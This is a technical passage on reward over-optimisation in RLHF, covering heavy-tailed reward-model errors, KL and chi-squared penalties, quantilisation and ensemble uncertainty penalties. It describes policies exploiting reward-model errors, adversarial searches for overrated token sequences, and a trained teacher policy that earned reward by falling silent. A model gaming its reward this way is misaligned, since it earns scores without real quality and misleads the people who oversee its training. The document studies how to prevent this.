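The obvious target KL is the one at which the gold reward peaks, and it depends on both the reward model and the algorithm. A trainer who retrains the reward model on more data, or replaces it with a larger one, needs a new target. The KL at which best-of-n peaks would be far too low a target for PPO.

In principle, a trainer could measure true reward early in a run, fit α and β′, and calculate the peak before reaching it. Dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by d gives a straight line in ln d, so two measurements are enough to fit both parameters. In the row of the first table with β′ = 0.25, the true gain is 1.05 at 4 nats and 1.41 at 16 nats, and the line through these two points puts the peak at 37 nats. If the second measurement is 5% too high, the predicted peak moves to 59 nats. A trainer would need many accurate measurements before trusting the forecast.

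The proxy reward can't replace those measurements. In the 2022 experiments, it kept rising while the gold score fell, eventually roughly in proportion to √KL, and it showed no bend or plateau where the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy curve. The same curve is compatible with a gold-score peak at 15 nats or at 150, because the peak's position depends on the reward model's error, and the proxy reward includes that error but can't be used to measure it.

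Finding the peak therefore requires a second source of judgement, such as new human comparisons. Lambert describes a cheaper method, from work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, that splits the preference data in half and trains one reward model on each half. The policy trains against the first model, and the second only scores it. In their run, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's after about 150,000 training samples. But two reward models trained on the same kind of data are likely to share some errors, and where they do, the second model's score will keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

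## Why a small KL can still allow a large reward error

A trainer who cannot locate the peak in true reward may not get even a small gain by choosing a very low target KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference and earning no more true reward than it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

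### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) for large t. Kwa's group calls it heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{\lambda t}\,P(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0$$

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a tail that falls as a power of t, such as 1/t², is heavy. When the sum of two heavy-tailed values is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

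### Large errors for little drift

In a hypothetical example, responses drawn from the reference policy have a reward-model error above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above one million therefore have probability 10⁻¹². A new policy raises this to 0.001 and otherwise chooses among responses exactly as the reference does. Its drift is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.0207-0.0010\approx 0.02\ \text{nats}$$

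and the change adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points to the expected proxy reward. Rarer and larger errors are an even better bargain:

| Error threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Drift in nats | Proxy reward added, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0027 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00034 | 100,000 |

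If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, moving 0.001 of the probability to errors above one million would produce a KL of about 500 million nats. Errors above about 7 would have a total probability of 10⁻¹². Moving 0.001 of the probability there would produce the same KL of 0.02 nats, because KL depends only on the probabilities, but would raise the average error by only about 0.007 points.

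The general proof uses the same construction. For any gain c, raising the probability of errors above t to c/t adds roughly c or more to the mean error. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays at about c nats.

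Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends on the finished response. As in the Gaussian example, drift measured over responses equals drift measured over rewards. Any distribution over responses, including the one used here, can be produced by some token-by-token policy.

A small drift can hardly change the true reward if that reward has light tails. If it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a drift of 0.02 nats can raise or lower it by at most 0.2, and a drift of 0.00034 nats by less than 0.03. "Catastrophic" here therefore means that optimisation achieves nothing, rather than that it causes a disaster. But if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, with very rare and very harmful responses, the same construction shows that a tiny drift could lower it without limit.

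### Fixed coefficients and target KLs

With heavy-tailed error, the penalised objective is unbounded for any fixed β. At β = 1,000,000, the change in the first row of the table incurs a penalty of almost 20,000 points, which is more than the reward it adds. The change in the third row incurs a penalty of about 340 and adds at least 100,000 to the reward. Raising β only moves the errors worth exploiting further into the tail. The optimal policy derived in the first section does not exist in this case, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite.

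A target KL does no better, because an adaptive controller lowers β when the KL is well below the target. All three policies in the table have a KL far below a target of, say, 6 nats, so the controller would lower β for each of them.

Kwa's group thinks that a policy held to a KL budget would probably gain almost no true reward. They imagine a policy that can adjust how good its ordinary responses are, how often it exploits a reward error, and how large that error is. Larger errors use more of the budget, so the policy must compensate by exploiting errors less often or giving up quality. Once the errors are huge, exploiting them less often reduces proxy reward far more than giving up quality does. This account of the incentives is plausible, but they don't prove it.

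The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that with a KL penalty, reward and drift are more likely to grow together, possibly with real gains in quality. A policy also has to sample an error before training can reinforce it. In the example, the largest error among 256,000 responses from the reference, the number of episodes in InstructGPT's run, would typically be about 600, so training would not encounter an error of one million. But raising the probability of errors above 600 to 1% requires only 0.07 nats of drift and adds at least 6 points. If the errors were normally distributed, the same drift could add less than 0.4 points.

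A trainer who checks the highest-scoring responses during training should notice errors of this size. A random sample of the finished model's answers would be much less informative, because at least 99% of them would look like the reference policy's.

### When the error has a light tail

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. The last step of their printed proof seems circular, but a direct argument works. Under independence, the error has no effect on the distribution of true reward at the optimum, as explained in the earlier section on fixed coefficients. That distribution is therefore the true reward's original distribution weighted by exp(true reward/β), and as β falls, the weighting shifts probability towards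 responses with higher true reward.

The argument needs somewhat thinner tails than the definition of "light" requires. If the proxy reward has an exponential tail with mean 1, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so there is no optimum at those values. A KL budget still limits the reward in this case.

The assumption that the error is independent of the true reward is harder to defend, and it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. High proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa's group says the average true reward approaches 0 as optimisation gets stronger. Direct calculation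 gives a limit of 1, but in either case stronger optimisation eventually stops helping.

They think this dependence also explains the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because responses with high error may tend to be bad in other ways. They say heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models could also explain it.

### Testing open reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and had Starling also score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

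Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the group also searched for high-scoring text by repeatedly changing tokens to raise the score. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would drift 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. With the same drift, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the average reward by almost 5 standard deviations if the scores were normally distributed.

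This is good evidence against an easy exploit of that kind in Starling, but the search covered very little of the space of possible text. A sample of 16,000 responses also can't show how common errors are at a probability of one in a trillion. The group measured the tails of the reward, not of the error, though they consider it unlikely that two heavy tails would cancel to give a light one.

A later attack, reported in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), did produce extreme scores. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model overrated. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. As the policy drifted, the Skywork score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then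 fell. The experiment differs substantially from ordinary RLHF because it passed raw token numbers to the reward model without the prompt. It also measured the tail under attack, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy.

### Bounded rewards

A reward model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are always bounded. But Kwa's group treats a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to sufficiently large values. A bound therefore helps only if it is low. Clipping every reward at one million would leave almost all of the 1,000-point gain in the first row of the table.

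A low bound on the reward removes the extreme result. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in expected reward to R√(KL/2), which is a tenth of R at 0.02 nats. But the limit is no longer useful at an ordinary target KL. At 2 nats it already allows a gain of R, the whole range, and adopting an exploit that the reference policy uses once in 1,000 responses requires a KL of at most 6.9 nats.

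The bound must also apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that averages the rewards first and then squashes the average into a fixed range. This leaves the error on any single response unbounded, so a policy can come close to the objective's maximum with almost no drift. The KL penalty then discourages it from moving further, even though its ordinary responses have not improved.

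Clipping can introduce its own error when the true reward has heavy tails, as financial returns do. An agent trained to trade shares with a clipped reward would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passed the clipping limit. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1.

### Limiting the probability ratio

The policy in the first row of the table makes some responses a billion times as likely as before. The KL stays small because it averages the logarithm of this ratio over all responses, but a direct limit on the ratio would prevent such large increases. Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and announced in its *New paper* (2015), imposes such a limit. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, so no response becomes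 more than 1/q times as likely as before.

With q = 0.001 in the heavy-tailed example, the quantiliser samples only responses with errors above about 32, and the expected error rises by about 61 points. Errors above one million still have a probability of only 10⁻⁹. Best-of-n sampling similarly cannot make any response more than n times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's guarantee and its limits. Suppose the proxy never underrates a response, and overrates the reference policy's responses by at most k on average. The quantiliser's true reward is then at least its proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, true reward falls short of proxy reward by at most 0.1. But if the proxy can underrate some responses without limit, these underestimates can cancel equally large overestimates in the average, and the guarantee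 no longer holds.

In Carey's experiments on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilisers beat agents that maximised the proxy. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on only one task, Hopper, and the quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation on the other two.

Limiting the ratio prevents extreme errors from dominating, but it doesn't make the proxy more accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in true reward from selecting only responses above a minimum proxy score eventually disappears as that minimum rises. A very small q has this effect. The limit must also apply to whole responses, because a limit of 2 at each token would allow a ratio of almost 17 million over 24 tokens.

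### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty makes large probability ratios expensive without setting a hard limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the divergence as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

For the first policy in the table, the KL divergence is 0.02 but the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under Huang's version of the penalty makes a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

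The divergence also has a direct connection to reward-model error. Let C be the average of the squared probability ratio under the reference policy, which equals 1 + 2D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under the reference. If that error is 0.1 and C is 25, the average error cannot exceed 0.5. KL gives no comparable limit without an assumption about the tails. (A chi-squared factor also appears in Tang, Chen and He's bound.)

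The same inequality shows that, under a chi-squared penalty, the expected proxy reward rises by at most σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. This bound holds whenever the variance is finite, as it is with a 1/t³ tail. A 1/t² tail is the borderline case where the variance becomes infinite, so even a chi-squared penalty cannot limit the reward there.

Huang's group built the penalty into a method that trains directly on preference pairs. The method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, adding the probability ratio to its logarithm. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any policy that the data cover well by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons. The proof assumes that preferences follow the usual log-odds model, that true rewards have a known range, and that the model can represent the optimal policy.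 The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy to be matched, and the group says it is unclear how to choose β from the data.

Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the proxy reward for a class of heavy tails that decay faster than any power law. In their experiments, they made the tails heavier by raising a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score for the policy rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. The transformation kept the scores in the same order, so the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons would not have revealed the heavier tail.

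All these runs used β = 1, and for a given policy a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the divergence, whereas the experiments used a penalty. In the 1/t² example, a policy that gives only responses with errors above one million has a Rényi divergence of 27.6 at every order. At β = 1, the penalty would subtract 27.6 points from its reward, while the errors would add at least a million.

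### Occupancy measures

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also recommends a chi-squared penalty, but applies it to the agent's occupancy measure, which describes how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. A small change in the probability of one action can lead an agent into states that the reference policy almost never reaches. Penalizing occupancy takes this into account, which penalizing action probabilities may not do.

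The method assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward then has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the whole proxy. A policy can gain at most σ√(1 − ρ²) × √(2D) from that part, where D is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. Subtracting this maximum from the total gain in proxy reward gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, up to a scale factor. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the same penalty strength, σ√(1 − ρ²).

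A stronger correlation therefore permits a weaker penalty. With σ = 1, the coefficient is 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.9. But knowing the correlation requires measuring the true reward, and if the proxy's variance is infinite under the reference policy, the bound gives no guarantee.

Laidlaw's group tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. Occupancy penalties gave better true reward than action penalties in every environment where they compared the two, and chi-squared was usually less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL. They had to estimate the divergence between occupancy measures with a separate neural network, and errors in its estimates could weaken the penalty. For a single written response, switching to occupancy penalties makes little difference, because the text so far already determines the state. The switch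 also doesn't fix the weakness of KL, and Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies.

### References that imitate uncertainly

All these alternatives measure change from the reference policy, so they depend on the reference giving bad behaviour a low enough probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to imitate people will often give such behaviour too much probability. In an unfamiliar situation, the training data doesn't show what people would do, so a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions.

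A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator but a large one from the people being imitated, even when the imitator is close to those people. Suppose the trained policy is identical to the imitator, and both take an action 1% of the time that people never take. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the KL divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's is only 0.01 nats, but the policy's KL divergence from people's behaviour is infinite.

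Cohen's group proves a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. For every program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some unprecedented event and then maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the existing data equally well. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must therefore give the second program at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first. A policy can then switch to maximising reward after the event while adding at most roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total KL from the imitator, however long it continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

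To look for a similar effect in practice, the group trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's replies. The reward was the positivity of each reply, scored from 0 to 1. They first tried a constant KL penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a good strategy or so strong that the policy never learned, so they enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead.

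The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the drift occurred early, as the policy established this silence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations above the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat policy's in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, the share that 10 nats implies, consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring the student. The individual rewards were bounded, so heavy-tailed scores did not contribute to this failure.

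The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the whole theory, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator and silence was simple for reasons other than maximising reward. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of people's behaviour is among the plausible models, a policy within a given KL limit of this cautious reference is also within that limit of people's actual behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language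 model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend an ensemble unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

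## Penalties that grow with the estimated error

A penalty that grows with the estimated error can either raise the KL coefficient β where the reward model seems unreliable or subtract an amount from the reward. The two changes affect the optimal policy differently, and neither can replace the other.

### Raising β or lowering the reward

Suppose each prompt has its own coefficient, β(x), and each response has its own deduction, u(x,y). The optimal policy keeps the form derived at the start:

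$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-u(x,y)}{\beta(x)}\right)$$

A higher β(x) keeps the policy closer to the reference on that prompt, but the response with the highest score still gains the most. A deduction from the reward can rank a response with a high but doubtful score below one with a lower, more reliable score. A deduction that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out and leaves the policy unchanged. Training therefore has to account for general doubt about a prompt by raising β(x), and for doubt about a particular response by lowering its reward.

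The earlier hypothetical Gaussian example gives a rule for choosing the KL coefficient, β. In that example, the true reward and the reward model's independent error are both normal with variance 1. Suppose the trainer will accept one nat of drift for half a point of true reward. With β = 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 points, but the policy drifts 4 nats, which exactly offsets the gain. With β = 1, the true reward rises by 1 point for 1 nat of drift, a net gain of half a point, and no other β does better. In general, under these assumptions, the best β is the value that would be best without reward model error, multiplied by 1 + (error variance ÷ true variance).

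If the trainer sets β once per batch, prompts with reliable reward estimates get the same coefficient as prompts with unreliable ones, and the policy moves towards a slightly different optimum at each update.

A separate coefficient for each response has an odder effect. If the trainer subtracts β(y) times the log-ratio from the reward, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta(y)}-1\right)$$

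where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response with a very large coefficient ends up at 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability, rather than at the reference probability itself. This happens because one response's contribution to the KL sum is negative when the policy produces it less often than the reference does, and a large coefficient turns that negative contribution into a bonus. With GRPO's k3 estimator in the loss, a very large coefficient does return the response to its reference probability.

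### Combining an ensemble of reward models

Coste and colleagues put their error estimate in the reward. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They then tried three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

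One member that greatly overrates a response can pull up the mean, so averaging is not a conservative rule. Taking the lowest score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it, but it also penalizes a good response whenever a single member scores it low. The variance rule lowers the score where the members' scores differ, by an amount that depends on λ.

These rules need scores on a common scale. Training does not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so two ensemble members could rank every response identically while one scores everything 10 points lower. That member would then always give the lowest score, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Subtracting each member's score for some standard response to the prompt from its other scores for that prompt removes the problem.

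In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. Only the mean still over-optimised with the flipped labels.

In PPO, the worst-case and variance rules reduced over-optimisation without a KL penalty but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 did, at no notable cost in gold score. Either rule thus let Coste and colleagues use a KL coefficient 20 times smaller than the 0.2 that a single reward model had needed. (They measured PPO's drift with the biased k2 estimator, so their figures in nats may not match those in other papers.)

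With flipped labels, disagreement among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. So the policy trained on the mean had been moving towards responses that only some members overrated. Ensembles with four and five members performed about equally well, and those with three did noticeably worse.

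### A formula that contains all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one expression. Instead of a single score, they give each response a probability distribution p over its possible rewards, with mean μ and variance σ². An imaginary adversary then replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat by which Q departs from p:

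$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is the policy's own optimisation problem with the sign of the reward reversed, and it has the same kind of solution: Q is proportional to p multiplied by exp(−r/β). If p is normal, the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β. The KL between the old and new distributions is σ²/(2β²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2β), and the corrected reward is

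$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is Coste's variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). A larger β penalizes the adversary more for departing from p, so the corrected reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score that any member gave as β approaches zero.

A real ensemble's scores may not be normally distributed. For example, if four members give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 0, the mean is 1.6, the variance is 0.64 and the lowest score is 0.

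| β | Exact corrected reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

The normal formula works well at β = 2, but at β = 0.1 it gives a value below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. If p has a heavy lower tail, the exact expression is minus infinity, and the policy would never give that response. In that case, they suggest using a low quantile of p instead.

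#### An example with two responses

In a hypothetical example, the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and β is 0.5. The estimated reward has mean 1 and variance 0.1 for A, and mean 1.5 and variance 1 for B. With these numbers, the correction subtracts exactly the variance.

| Reward used | A | B | Optimal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 73% |
| μ − σ²/(2β) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 31% |
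| μ + σ²/(2β) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 94% |

The correction makes B the less likely response instead of the more likely one. The policy drifts 0.11 nats towards B without the correction and 0.07 nats towards A with it. Raising β could not have done this, because B would keep 52% of the probability even at β = 5, and no value of β would take it below 50%.

The last row comes from another derivation in the same paper. It uses the Bayesian interpretation of the optimal policy, in which exp(r/β) is the evidence for a response, and averages that evidence over the possible rewards. Very high rewards dominate the average, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. A trainer who maximises expected reward would use the first row, because the variance doesn't affect an expectation. Whether to be cautious therefore doesn't follow from the mathematics. The practical argument for caution is that training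 pushes the policy towards high scores, and when scores contain errors, the highest ones tend to be too high.

#### Why the variance weight need not depend on β

The β that limits the policy's drift need not equal the β that limits the adversary. Hahami and colleagues set them equal "for simplicity" but say the adversary's could be a multiple, cβ, which would make the corrected reward μ − σ²/(2cβ).

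Keeping λ equal to β has an advantage when the reward scale changes. If a new reward model doubles the scale of its scores and the trainer doubles β to match, the correction also doubles and the optimal policy stays the same. A fixed λ would need a separate adjustment.

At the small coefficients common in practice, though, equal values make the rule extremely cautious. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 implies a variance weight of 25, so an extra variance of 0.02 would cancel a lead of half a point. At β = 0.01, the weight is 50. Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 when they measured disagreement in PPO, found 0.5 best for best-of-n sampling, and reported that most reasonable values worked. Lowering the weight from 50 to 0.1 requires c = 500. It also isn't obvious why the deduction should grow as β falls, since lowering β doesn't make a reward model's score for any given response less reliable.

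A deduction based on variance could prevent the extreme exploits that Kwa and colleagues described, whatever its weight, if the variance estimate responds to them at all. With the tied rule, the deduction exceeds an error of size e whenever σ is larger than √(2βe). At β = 0.5, a standard deviation of just over 1,000 points would cancel an error of one million. If all members of an ensemble made the same error, they would not disagree, so the deduction would be zero.

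### A coefficient that follows the reward

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changed the KL coefficient β instead. The model was trained to find the button or field in a screenshot that matches a description. A program gave each response up to one point for its format and one point for placing the target inside the correct box. The "Adversarial KL Factor" multiplies β by the response's reward divided by 2, the maximum reward, so a well-formatted answer gets the full β if it is correct and half if it is wrong.

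They reasoned that high-reward responses are the most likely to lead to over-optimisation, and that the ordinary penalty barely restrains a response the original model already gives often. But a high reward isn't evidence of an error, and in this task the most strongly penalised responses are mostly correct.

With a learned reward model, a high score is some evidence of an error. If the error is normal and independent of the true reward, the expected error rises linearly with the score. Subtracting the expected error from the reward would only shrink all the scores by the same proportion, which has the same effect as raising β for every response. A trainer can't tell from the score alone which of two equally high-scoring responses the reward model has misjudged.

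After 500 training steps, the accuracy on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for this task, was:

| β | KL factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement from 85.6% to 87.4% to the factor, and the poor result in the last row to a β that was too small. The second explanation is hard to accept, because the run with no penalty scored 84.7%. The factor can only reduce β, so the last run had practically no penalty either, and the two runs should have scored about the same. A gap of 7 points between nearly identical settings suggests that chance variation between runs could account for the 1.8-point gain.

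### Uncertainty and β in direct preference optimisation

In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) raises β on uncertain batches, which sounds like an error-dependent penalty but has nearly the opposite purpose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Let M be the policy's log-ratio to the reference for the preferred response minus its log-ratio for the rejected one. The strength with which a pair pushes M upwards is proportional to

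$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta M}}$$

When training starts, the margin M is zero and the push is β/2, so doubling β makes the policy learn from the pair twice as fast. Later, a larger β restrains the policy. If people choose the preferred response 73% of the time, training settles where βM = 1, which is a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 but only 5 at β = 0.2. For a single pair, raising β strengthens the push until βM reaches about 1.28, which is a margin of almost 13 nats at β = 0.1.

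Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, has two controls. The fast one multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H measures the entropy of the batch, so that the policy learns more from pairs it finds ambiguous. At H = 0.5, it triples β. The slow one adjusts a baseline β to move a moving average of the KL towards a target, much like the controllers described earlier. When the average is twice the target, the baseline rises by about 1% per step.

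The two controls rely on different effects of β. Chai argues that a high β amplifies updates and so causes drift, but the slow control raises β when drift is excessive. Raising β would limit drift in a long training run, where a higher β means smaller final margins. The experiments lasted only 120 steps on about 300 pairs, so most margins were probably still small enough for a higher β to speed up the drift.

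Two language models judged the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all from a single random seed. DualLoop-DPO beat DPO with a fixed β in 86% of comparisons, and beat an older method with a changing β in 91% according to one judge and 64% according to the other. Removing the fast control lowered the 86% win rate to 80%, so the response to uncertainty contributed only part of the gain. On a set of safety prompts, every version of DPO did worse than the original model, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons against it.

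Neither method estimates reward-model error. GuirlVG's factor depends on the size of the reward. DualLoop-DPO has no reward model, and its entropy measure can be high because the model has more to learn or because people disagree about the answer. Updating more strongly on a batch makes sense only in the first case. Chai checked for label noise by having 90 prompts judged three more times, and found that about 7% of the judgements changed, both when entropy was high and when it was low.

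### AdvPO's cheaper estimate

Keeping five reward models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an error estimate from one. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the embedding e, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The estimate assumes that the embedding is sound and that the error comes from the weights:

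$$U(x,y)=b\,\sqrt{e^{\top}M_D^{-1}e},\qquad M_D=\lambda I+\sum_{i\in D}e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The matrix M_D adds up the embeddings of all the responses in the reward model's training data, plus a small constant term, and b sets the confidence level. Statisticians use the same expression for the uncertainty of a prediction in linear regression. Suppose there are only two directions, and M_D is 10,000 in the first, where there was plenty of data, and 1 in the second, where there was almost none. A response whose embedding has length 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.01b if the embedding points in the first direction and b if it points in the second. The trainer inverts M_D only once, so each estimate takes little compute.

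The proof that U bounds the reward error assumes an infinitely wide network, so the practical evidence matters more. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on a task of summarising Reddit posts, and using five models instead of three didn't help.

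Their training method, AdvPO, doesn't deduct U from each response's reward. It looks for the single set of last-layer weights, within the plausible range, that makes the policy look worst overall compared with a set of reference responses, such as answers written by people. If g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of the reference responses, the deduction is

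$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M_D^{-1}g}$$

This is less cautious than deducting from each response separately, because opposite errors can cancel. If a mistake in the weights overrates one response, it underrates another whose embedding deviates by the same amount in the opposite direction. The average of the two is then correct, and AdvPO deducts nothing, while a rule that treats responses separately would penalise both.

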